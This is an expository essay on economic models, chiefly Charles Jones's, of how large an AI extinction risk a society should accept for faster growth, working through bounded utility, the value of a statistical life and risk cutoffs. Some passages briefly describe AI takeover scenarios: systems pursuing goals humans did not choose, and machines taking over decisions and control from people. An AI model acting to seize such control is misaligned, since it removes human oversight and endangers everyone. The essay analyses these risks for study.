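# Bounded utility and the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk in economic models of AI

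## Consumption, utility and the value of a year of life

Advanced artificial intelligence might make economies grow far faster than they ever have, and it might also cause human extinction. Several economists have calculated how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for that growth. Their answers depend mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly enough, there is a limit to how much a person can benefit from consumption (economists call this bounded utility), and even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk.

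Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University, asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a later talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he called this the Oppenheimer question. In the film *Oppenheimer*, physicists work out before the first atomic test whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and find that the chance is really small, and Jones asks how small would be small enough. In his version, AI raises growth from the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years to 10%, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. In the slides for another talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he asks whether you would accept a 1% chance, or a 10% chance. Living standards would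 take about 24 years to rise tenfold at 10% growth, compared with about 116 years at 2%.

### Why growth and danger may arrive together

Jones regards the two outcomes as correlated. Growth depends on new ideas, and the researchers who find them are scarce and slow to train. A program that could do research could run in as many copies as the hardware allowed, so a shortage of researchers would no longer limit growth. The same ability could help a malicious user design a lethal virus, or leave humans facing a system more capable than they are, with goals they did not choose. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones suggested only that the two outcomes may go together, and allowed that both may be unlikely.

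Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that the automation that speeds up growth would also take control away from people. In their account, growth takes off once machines can do every economically valuable task, because people can keep building computing hardware, whose capacity has historically grown by 20 to 30% a year, while each person has only one brain. Slow human decision-making then becomes the remaining bottleneck. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to firms that do not, so machines take over the decisions, and human survival comes to depend on the machines' goals.

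The growth and the danger from AI need not arrive together, however. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that still need a human, will hold growth back until machines take over the vast majority of them, whereas damage to a single link can cause large losses. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab well before it raises incomes much. If that is right, some of the danger comes before the growth, and a calculation that assumes they arrive together makes the tradeoff look better than it is.

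### Utility and the planner

Economists compare lives with living standards by measuring both in utility. Utility, written u(c), is the value a person gets from consuming an amount c of goods and services in a given year. Jones, like much of macroeconomics, uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility functions, in which a single number, the risk-aversion coefficient γ (gamma), determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The value of one more dollar, u′(c), is c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves that value when γ is 1, cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2, and to an eighth when γ is 3. These proportions are the same at every level of consumption, which is why the name includes "constant relative".

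Suppose a coin toss would permanently double your consumption on heads and permanently cut it on tails. Someone with γ = 1 would accept a cut of at most half, someone with γ = 2 at most a third, and someone with γ = 3 at most about a quarter. None of these attitudes seems strange, and economists still disagree about which value of γ best describes real people. But the difference between 1 and 2 matters enormously when the gamble is over human extinction.

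Adding up the value of each successive dollar gives a utility of log c when γ = 1 and c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise. If today's average American consumption equals 1, log utility is 0 today, 0.69 after consumption doubles, 2.3 after a tenfold rise and 4.6 after a hundredfold rise. Every further tenfold rise adds another 2.3, so log utility has no upper bound, even though its curve flattens. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, and the same consumption levels give −1, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.01. With γ = 3, it is −1/(2c²), which gives −0.5, −0.125, −0.005 and −0.00005. In both cases, utility approaches an upper bound of zero. The same bound applies for any γ above 1, because the exponent 1−γ is then negative and the whole term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows.

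These models use an imagined planner who chooses for everyone so as to maximise expected total utility. The planner adds up everybody's utility in each possible future, weights each future by its probability, and discounts later years at a rate ρ (rho). If N people each consume c every year for ever, the total is N·u(c)/ρ, so at a discount rate of 1% an endless future is worth a hundred times a single year. Jones adds the mortality rate to ρ and subtracts the birth rate to get the effective rate at which the planner discounts future welfare.

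A planner of this kind sees no difference between an event certain to kill 10% of the population and a 10% chance of killing everybody, since each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones concedes that many people feel the second is worse, and that including this preference in the model could make its results more cautious.

### Why death sits at zero

The planner also has to assign a utility to being dead. Jones sets it at zero, which is a free choice in the way that the zero of a thermometer is. What it does is force a decision about the living. With γ = 2 the bare CRRA expression is −1/c, a negative number at every level of consumption, so a planner who used it as it stands would rank extinction above any human life, however rich. To avoid this Jones adds a positive constant, ū (u-bar):

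u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ is greater than 1, the second term never rises above zero, so ū is the upper bound on yearly utility, no matter how high consumption is.

In most of economics, such a constant doesn't affect choices. A shopper choosing between bread and shoes, for example, makes the same choice whatever number is added to the utility of both. The constant matters when a choice affects the length of life, as Hall and Jones (2007) explain in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, crediting the point to the economist Sherwin Rosen. In their simplest model, lifetime utility is the number of years lived multiplied by u(c), so a higher constant makes each extra year worth more compared with extra goods. They used this to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health, and Jones applied the same function to dangerous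 technologies in *Life and Growth* (2013), a draft of an article that appeared in 2016.

So ū carries the whole judgement of how good it is to be alive, and the model needs evidence to pin it down. Jones gets at it through the value of a year of life, v. A year of life yields u(c). Dividing by u′(c), the value of one more dollar, turns that into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses it in multiples of a year's consumption:

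v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

With CRRA utility u′(c)·c is c^(1−γ). Dividing ū by this gives ūc^(γ−1), and dividing the second term of u(c) by it leaves 1/(1−γ). Hence

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the denominator of v values all of that consumption at the low value of the last dollar. The numerator also includes the value of the first dollars, which buy food and shelter worth far more than they cost. If every dollar were worth the same and ū were zero, v would equal 1.

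### What a statistical life is

The evidence for v comes from the price people put on small risks. US agencies call the resulting figure the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the agency has proposed calling it the value of mortality risk reduction to prevent that misunderstanding.

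Economists infer this value largely from wages. Dangerous jobs pay more than similar safe ones, and the premium shows what workers want in exchange for the extra risk. W. Kip Viscusi, who developed the modern estimates, told Merrefield in *Q&A* that he has also looked at what buyers pay for safer cars and at house prices near hazardous waste sites, and that surveys produce fairly similar estimates. Until about 1980, agencies counted little more than a dead worker's lost earnings, which came to a few hundred thousand dollars. Viscusi's figures were roughly ten times higher.

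Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million. Dividing by 40, without discounting later years, gives $250,000 per year of life. Average annual consumption in his calibration is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption, is a little over 6, which he rounds to 6.

Both inputs have risen since. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $10.2 million for 2017 and $14.2 million for 2025. Consumption per person rose from $40,662 to $61,285 over the same years, according to *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Repeating Jones's division gives 6.3 for 2017 and 5.8 for 2025, so 6 is still a fair round number. But the steady ratio is no evidence either way on whether v changes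 as people get richer, because the department scales up an older estimate for prices and real incomes.

A weakness of the calibration is that it relies on evidence from small risks. The EPA's regulations typically change a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, while the Oppenheimer question is about risks of 1% or 10%. The value of removing a small risk can't simply be scaled up to a large one. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000, which is already more than a year's income for the average American, and removing a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone has. Jones's model avoids this problem because it takes only the value of life at today's consumption from the wage evidence and leaves the rest to the utility curve. But its results then depend heavily on the curve being right far from where anyone has measured it.

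### How the value of a year rises with consumption

Setting v = 6 at c = 1 gives ū = 6 when γ = 1, ū = 7 when γ = 2 and ū = 6.5 when γ = 3. The table shows the resulting utility and value of a year of life at other levels of consumption.

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | u, γ = 1 | u, γ = 2 | u, γ = 3 | v, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | v, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
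| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.375 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |
| Unlimited | no bound | 7.0 | 6.5 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

With γ = 2, the average American's utility is already 6, where death is 0 and 7 is the limit that utility approaches as consumption grows. That is 86% of the limit. With γ = 3, the figure is 92%.

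This is enough to answer the opening question in its simplest form, where consumption either stays the same forever or rises tenfold at once. Population and discounting affect both sides equally and cancel. The planner takes the gamble if the chance of survival times u(10) exceeds u(1), so the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 28% when γ = 1, 13% when γ = 2 and 7.6% when γ = 3. If consumption became infinite instead of rising tenfold, the last two limits would rise only to 14.3% and 7.7%, but with log utility (γ = 1) the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. These limits are somewhat generous because economies also grow without AI, and a planner who expects that growth has less to gain by gambling. Growiec and Prettner, whose planner faces similar choices, likewise report that only unbounded utility could overturn their cautious baseline result.

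The same utility curves give implausible results at low consumption. With γ = 2, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,100. Taken literally, this means that people below those thresholds would be better off dead. In *Life and Growth*, Jones noted that such a threshold exists and set it aside as very low for plausible parameters. But by his later estimate, Americans live about 50 times better than people in the least developed countries, which implies consumption there of around $800 a year, far below both thresholds. The calibration describes someone at or above the average American's standard of living, and it would be a mistake to infer from it how much the world's poor value their lives.

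For people who are already well off, the most important fact about v is that it rises with consumption for every γ of 1 or more, slowly in the log case (γ = 1) and steeply above it. After consumption doubles once, a year of life is worth 6.7 years of consumption when γ = 1, 13 when γ = 2 and 25.5 when γ = 3. At γ = 3, the utility of the year itself rises only from 6 to 6.375, but an extra dollar now adds so little utility that it takes a great many of them to make up for a lost year. Today, a 1% chance of losing a year of life is about as bad for the average American as losing 6% of that year's consumption. Once consumption has doubled, the same risk is as bad as losing about 13% of a year's consumption at γ = 2, and more than 25% at γ = 3.

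## How long to run a technology that brings both growth and danger

Because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, a risk worth running today may not be worth running once AI has made everyone richer. Jones builds his first model around this point. In it, an AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs, and every year of use carries the same extinction risk, δ. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to run the AI.

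### The stopping rule

After T years of use, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If g is 10% and δ is 1%, ten years of use multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival. Jones simplifies further by having all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start: either everybody dies immediately, or N people consume the higher amount for ever. Expected utility is then

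e^(−δT) · N·u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

Now consider one more year of use. It adds a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ·u(c) of yearly utility in expectation. It also adds g·c to consumption, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), so the gain is g·c·u′(c). Population and the discount rate cancel again, and dividing both sides by u′(c)·c turns the left-hand side into δ times v(c), the value of a year of life. Another year is worthwhile as long as

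δ·v(c) < g,

and the planner stops at the level of consumption c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. Putting in the CRRA formula for v and solving gives

c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)) when γ > 1, or e^(g/δ − ū) when γ = 1.

Consumption reaches c* at time T* = log(c*/c₀)/g. If v is already above g/δ at today's consumption, the best T is zero, so the planner never starts using the technology.

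### Jones's results for 10% growth

Jones sets g at 10%, which he thinks gives AI the benefit of the doubt. In the kind of growth model he uses, that rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. For δ he uses 1% and 2% a year, values he calls "completely made up". With v = 6 today, he gets the following results.

| γ | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of use, δ = 2% |
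|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The γ = 2 line can be checked by hand. The upper bound ū is 7, so v = 7c − 1. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 when δ is 1%, so c = 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption growing at 10% a year takes log(1.57)/0.1 = 4.5 years to reach that level. At 1% a year, the extinction risk over that period is 4.4%. With log utility, v is 6 + log c, so the planner doesn't stop until log c has risen by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

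The planner with γ = 2 gains little even from the best plan, which is to run the AI for 4.5 years. Utility rises from 6 to 6.36 if humanity survives, but multiplying by the chance of survival lowers that to 6.08. Running the AI for ten years would eliminate the gain, and running it for 40 years, as the log planner does, would reduce expected utility to 4.7.

### When to start and when to stop

The last column of the table is the same for every γ because v is 6 today whatever γ is, and the planner starts only if δ is below g/v(c₀), which is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Planners with very different attitudes to risk therefore agree on whether to begin, but they disagree about when to stop because γ determines how fast v climbs from 6. The abrupt change in the log case, from 40 years of use to none, comes from picking one value of δ on each side of 1.7%.

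Each entry gives the years of use and the total extinction risk for another value of δ, still with 10% growth.

| Annual extinction risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |

With log utility, a lower annual extinction risk δ leads the planner to accept a higher total risk, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. The total approaches 63% as δ approaches zero. With bounded utility, the total never exceeds about 5.4% when γ = 2, or 2.9% when γ = 3, whatever the values of g and δ. These ceilings seem more useful than the entries in Jones's own table because they don't depend on his invented values of δ.

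In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a lower extinction risk than before, 1% in total over about ten years, and cites a survey of experts whose median estimate was 5%. Spread evenly over ten years, these are roughly 0.1% and 0.5% a year. Both are well below 1.7%, so every planner in the simple model would start using the technology.

### Why richer societies refuse smaller risks

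The starting threshold g/v(c) applies at any level of consumption, and it falls as v rises. At twice today's US consumption, the highest annual risk at which a planner would start running the technology is 1.5% when γ = 1, 0.77% when γ = 2 and 0.39% when γ = 3. At ten times today's consumption, the figures are 1.2%, 0.14% and 0.015%. In the extreme case, according to a summary of Jones's lecture for Markus' Academy, an online series from Princeton, a society is so rich without AI that it should accept no risk from it.

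Whether a planner accepts the AI therefore depends on when it is offered. Suppose the AI carries a 1% annual extinction risk and consumption grows by 2% a year without it. In about 23 years, Americans would be 57% richer, and a planner with γ = 2 who was first offered the AI at that point would turn it down. With γ = 3, the planner would turn it down after 12 years, and with log utility only after 200.

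The same reasoning gives the opposite result for poorer people. At half the average American's consumption, the threshold is 4% a year when γ = 2. Jones concluded in his interview with SIEPR that poor countries might tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. The direction is plausible, but the utility curves are so unreliable at low consumption that the size of the difference means little.

### Adding ordinary growth

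Jones simplifies by assuming that growth and risk arrive all at once and that the economy does not grow without AI. Both assumptions look questionable, but the first does not change the result. If consumption rises gradually and the risk comes year by year, the planner still compares a probability δ of losing the whole future with a permanent rise of g in consumption, and stops at the same c*.

The second simplification matters a great deal. If the economy would grow at a rate g₀ anyway, the AI contributes only g − g₀. Extinction also destroys more, because it wipes out a future in which people would have become richer without taking the risk. For γ above 1, the planner now stops when

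ūc^(γ−1) · (ρ + (γ−1)g₀)/ρ − 1/(γ−1) = (g − g₀)/δ,

and in the log case when ū + log c + g₀/ρ reaches the same ratio. Setting g₀ to zero gives Jones's rule back. With 2% ordinary growth and 10% growth under AI, the highest annual risk at which the planner would start today becomes:

| γ | No ordinary growth | 2% growth, ρ = 1% | 2% growth, ρ = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.40% | 0.84% |
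| 3 | 1.7% | 0.25% | 0.64% |

Planners therefore no longer agree about when to start, and the discount rate no longer cancels out. A patient planner is more cautious because they give more weight to the prosperity that would come anyway. At Jones's 1% annual risk, planners with γ = 2 or 3 now refuse to start whether the discount rate ρ is 1% or 4%. Even the log planner, who ran the AI for 40 years in the original model, is indifferent about starting when ρ is 1% and runs it for only 15 years when ρ is 4%.

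Smaller growth gains reduce the threshold further, so the results in Jones's table depend heavily on its assumption of 10% growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, and experts expected around 4% if AI progressed rapidly. If consumption per person grew at 4% with AI and 2% without it, the planner with γ = 2 and ρ = 1% would accept an annual risk of only 0.1%.

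### Waiting for a safer version

A planner who refuses the AI today might still want it later. Jones acknowledges that it could be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can, and says his calculation applies from then on. But while the planner waits, ordinary growth lowers the risk that people are willing to accept, so the AI's risk has to fall faster than that for the planner to adopt it later.

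Suppose the annual risk starts at 1%, falls by 10% a year while the AI stays switched off, and stays constant once use begins. With γ = 2, 2% ordinary growth and ρ = 1%, the AI first becomes worth using after about 12 years, when both the risk and the threshold are about 0.31%. The planner does better by waiting longer, because each extra year of research makes the whole period of use safer. The best plan is to wait about 39 years and then use the AI for 22 years, at a total extinction risk of 0.4%. With ρ = 4%, the best plan is to wait about 20 years and then use it for 13 years, at a total risk of 1.8%.

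These long waits depend on an assumed rate of safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, and treats this as the central problem for any rule that slows AI development. His own scenario assumes much faster progress. Using judgements from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways to slow frontier AI companies, he estimates that a company devoting all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that pace, a 1% annual risk would drop below the 0.4% threshold in about four months.

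Delay also causes a smaller loss in Gan's model than in the simple calculation, because computing power quadruples every year. A company that would have used half its computing power for development can follow the same path a year later with only an eighth, and use the computing power this frees for safety. In the version where customers lose the least, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan models catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. He doesn't convert the customers' loss and the reduction in risk into a common unit.

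### Danger that outlasts the period of use

Jones's planner can switch the AI off, keep all the wealth the AI has created and face no further danger. Gan separates "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a more capable system, from "state hazard", the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. Jones's δ behaves like step hazard, since it ends when progress ends. If state hazard matters, halting progress leaves some of the danger in place, and slower progress means more time exposed to it.

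Even a small extinction risk can outweigh the benefit of unlimited consumption if the risk is permanent. Suppose AI provides unlimited consumption immediately but adds a permanent annual extinction risk r. The planner then discounts the future at ρ + r instead of ρ. With γ = 2, ρ = 1%, and annual utility of 6 at current consumption and 7 at unlimited consumption, AI is worth having only if 7/(1% + r) exceeds 6/1%. This requires r to be below about 0.17% a year, even if the economy would never grow without AI.

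Growiec and Prettner examine a related case in which the annual extinction risk rises as consumption grows. They find a real tradeoff only when γ is around 1 or lower. When they cap the annual risk, planners with γ above 1 still tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Planners with γ of 1 or below tolerate much more, and their tolerance depends more on how fast the economy grows.

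The assumption that an economy is safe if it never adopts the AI is also open to challenge. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation carries its own risk, and some technological progress can lower the total danger.

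## A single gamble for faster growth or unlimited consumption

In Jones's second model, the planner can no longer turn AI off and must either adopt it permanently or never use it. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption, when everyone dies with probability δ, so the model doesn't require an estimate of the risk in each year of use. If humanity survives, consumption either grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%, or immediately becomes infinite (a singularity). The risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest one-time extinction risk at which the planner would still adopt AI, and anyone with an estimate of the actual risk can compare the two. The cutoffs are much higher if AI also lowers death rates, but if death rates are unchanged, the only benefit is extra consumption.

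### Welfare with and without AI

Population and consumption now change over time, so the planner's total becomes an integral:

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · N_t · u(c_t) dt.

The population N_t grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, and consumption per person c_t grows at the rate g. The effective discount rate is d = ρ − b + m, which must be positive for the total to be finite. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so d is 2%, and a person's utility 35 years from now counts about half as much as it does today.

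When γ is above 1, yearly utility equals the upper bound ū minus a shortfall of c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). The bound never changes, so its discounted total is ū/d. The shortfall shrinks by (γ−1)g a year as people get richer, so the planner in effect discounts it at the faster rate d + (γ−1)g. This gives

U(g, m) = N₀ · [ū/d − (c₀^(1−γ)/(γ−1)) / (d + (γ−1)g)].

Extinction has a utility of zero, so the planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The two sides are equal at the cutoff:

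δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, ū is 7 and the shortfall is 1. If utility stayed at its upper bound forever, welfare per person alive today would be 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth of 2% leaves a total shortfall of 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare without AI is 325. Growth of 10% reduces the total shortfall to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which raises welfare to 341.7. A singularity eliminates the shortfall and raises welfare to 350. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for a singularity.

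If living standards stayed as they are today, welfare would be 6/0.02 = 300. Ordinary growth adds 25, which leaves 25 of the 350 for AI to provide. The gamble puts the other 325 at risk to get some or all of that 25.

Jones's table covers γ = 1.01, 2 and 3, with 1.01 standing in for log utility because his formula requires γ to be above 1. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post that works through the same equations, puts people's measured γ at about 1.5, which falls in the wide gap between the table's first two values. Repeating the calculation for γ = 1.5 fills that gap.

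| γ | Upper bound ū | Welfare without AI | Welfare at 10% growth | Welfare in a singularity | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 5,300 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 333.3 | 371.4 | 400 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 325.0 | 341.7 | 350 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 325 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If the one-off risk were 5%, the median estimate in the expert survey that Jones cites, a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept the gamble for 10% growth. A planner with γ = 2 would narrowly refuse it for 10% growth but accept it for a singularity, and a planner with γ = 3 would refuse both. Plausible values of γ therefore lead to different decisions at the level of risk that experts estimate.

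In slides from July 2025, Jones explains the low cutoffs by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, but people do need more years to enjoy the high living standards they already have. The slides give the cutoff for γ = 2 or 3 as 2% or less. That fits the working paper's result for γ = 3, but the paper's cutoff for γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

### Is 10% growth as good as a singularity?

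Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year would be just as good as a singularity, because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. At that rate, $40,000 a year takes about a century to reach $1 billion. But when γ is 2, the planner needs far less than $1 billion, and growth of 10% delivers two-thirds of the welfare gain from a singularity. That share is 73% when γ is 3 but less than 4% when γ is 1.01, so Jones's claim depends on extra consumption losing its value quickly.

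harsimony likewise notes that going from 10% growth to infinite growth barely changes the results. This is true of the cases in which AI also cuts death rates, but with death rates unchanged and γ = 2, the cutoff rises by nearly half, from 4.9% to 7.1%.

A smaller increase in growth justifies much less risk. If AI raised growth to 4% instead of 10%, the cutoff would be 2.5% when γ is 2 and 1.0% when γ is 3. With growth of 30%, the cutoffs would still be only 6.3% and 2.3%.

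The planner accepts less risk if the singularity comes later. If the planner takes the whole risk today but the economy grows at its ordinary 2% for another 30 years before consumption becomes infinite, the cutoff with γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 2.3%. Most of the benefit of a singularity comes in the early decades, before ordinary growth has made people much richer.

### The most that any growth can justify

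For a singularity, the cutoff reduces to a short formula. Since no amount of growth can beat infinite consumption, it is also a ceiling on the risk that any growth could justify:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/d).

Here v, the value of a year of life, is still 6, and g₀ is the growth rate without AI. The fraction containing v is the gap between current utility and its upper bound, as a share of that bound. With γ = 2 it is 1/7, which was the limit on acceptable risk in the earlier calculation without ordinary growth.

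The fraction containing g₀ corrects for the gains that ordinary growth would deliver without the gamble. With γ = 2, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 2%, it is one half, because ordinary growth would make up half of the discounted shortfall. Multiplying 1/7 by 1/2 gives 1/14, or 7.1%. With γ = 3, the two fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, which give 1/39, or 2.6%. A higher γ lowers the ceiling both because people start nearer to the bound and because ordinary growth closes the remaining gap faster.

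A more patient planner accepts less risk here too. If the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%, the singularity cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. According to Jones, this happens because extinction would destroy an endless future, while a singularity provides only limited utility.

That explanation seems incomplete. If ordinary growth is zero, the fraction containing g₀ equals 1 whatever the discount rate, so a planner with γ = 2 accepts a 1 in 7 risk however patient they are, even though an endless future is still at stake. The cutoff goes to zero because an economy growing at 2% eventually gets close to the upper bound. To a very patient planner, a singularity only brings forward a level of welfare that humanity would have reached anyway, and the time saved is a tiny part of the future.

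With log utility, by contrast, a more patient planner accepts more risk. In exchange for 10% growth, the planner accepts a 36% risk of extinction when the discount rate is 2% and a 60% risk when it is 0.55%. The accepted risk approaches 80% as the discount rate approaches zero. Utility under ordinary growth never catches up with utility under fast growth, so a planner who cares more about the distant future gains more from fast growth.

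### Why the distance to the bound matters more than having one

For a singularity, whether utility is bounded matters in principle. With γ at 1 or below, utility is unbounded and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, even 99.9%. Jones's statement that the acceptable risk "depends critically on whether flow utility is bounded" could be read too broadly, to mean that the planner is cautious whenever utility is bounded and reckless whenever it isn't.

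Utility is also bounded at γ = 1.01, but the cutoff there is 93%. The bound is 106, about 18 times today's utility of 6, so a planner who could jump to it would accept a very high risk of extinction to do so. As γ rises, the cutoff falls smoothly, to 50% at γ = 1.13, 25% at γ = 1.33 and 10% at γ = 1.77.

The cutoff for 10% growth doesn't jump at γ = 1 either. It falls from 37.8% at γ = 0.99, where utility is unbounded, to 36.4% with log utility and 35.0% at γ = 1.01, where utility is bounded. The bound makes little difference to a planner choosing between 2% and 10% growth, because people would approach it only in the very distant future.

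Closing half of the remaining distance to the bound takes 1/(γ−1) doublings of consumption, which is one doubling when γ is 2, two when it is 1.5, and a hundred when it is 1.01. At 10% growth, a hundred doublings take almost 700 years, and at a 2% discount rate the planner gives a year that far away about a millionth of the weight of the current year. The two cutoffs at γ = 1.01 are so far apart because a singularity brings the whole gain immediately, while 10% growth brings most of it so late that the planner gives it almost no weight.

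Jones calls the result for γ of 1 or below "unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on values above 1. It is reasonable to reject a value of γ because it leads to an unacceptable gamble, but anyone who does so should also reject 1.01, since a 93% risk of extinction is hardly more appealing than a 99.9% risk. The objection applies to any value of γ that puts the bound far away, so it gives no reason to draw the line exactly at 1.

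### A bound that new products could raise

The ceiling formula assumes that the upper bound on utility is fixed. Trammell disputes this in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk for the Global Priorities Institute. He imagines a past society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists might find that the value of extra horses falls quickly and conclude that utility has an upper bound. Yet a middle-class person today, with medicine, electronics and a varied diet, seems better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else. On this view, more of the existing goods only moves people towards the current ceiling, while sufficiently different new goods raise it.

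In his model, a person's utility is the sum of the utility from each good, which is bounded separately for each one. The overall bound is therefore proportional to the number of goods, and welfare can grow without limit as long as people keep inventing new ones. A new product counts only if it provides something that existing goods don't. A loaf twice the size of the old one wouldn't count, because two old loaves already provide the same thing.

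Jones's cutoffs are very sensitive to this possibility because they depend on utility already being close to its bound. Suppose that, with γ = 2, a singularity also brought new goods that raised the bound by 10%, from 7 to 7.7, and that these goods would never have existed otherwise. Welfare with AI would then be 385 instead of 350, and the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 15.6%. If the new goods doubled the bound, the cutoff would be 54%. These figures overstate the effect if ordinary research would have produced the same goods later, because AI would then only make them available sooner. Still, the low cutoffs depend on AI supplying only more of what people can already buy, which seems unlikely for a technology that speeds up invention.

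We can't tell from measured economic growth how much the bound would move. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example in which the supply of food grows by 5% a year until somebody invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1%. People are better off with both, but they gradually shift their spending to the scarcer good, and measured growth falls towards 1%. Measured growth might likewise be modest if an AI produced wonderful new goods, and rapid if it made existing goods almost free, even though that might add little to welfare. Jones's planner, who knows only the growth rate, can't tell these cases apart.

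### Whether the result only restates its premise

Some readers have objected that the model only formalises an obvious assumption, that rich people should not risk much for extra wealth if it is worth little to them. Many of the inputs are also unknown or matters of opinion, so putting numbers on them may suggest false precision.

There is a good deal of truth in this. If the planner's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, it takes no economic theory to work out that unlimited consumption could justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. The equations also provide no evidence that 7 is the right limit.

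But the answer doesn't follow just from extra wealth losing its value. That also happens with log utility, where the planner accepts a 36% risk for faster growth and almost any risk for a singularity. For the cutoff to be a few per cent, extra consumption must lose its value fast enough, and a year of life must already be worth several times a year's consumption. The model shows how these two quantities combine, with the value of a year of life inferred from the pay people accept for dangerous work. It also shows that ordinary growth halves the singularity cutoff at γ = 2, which is easy to miss when thinking only about the value of wealth.

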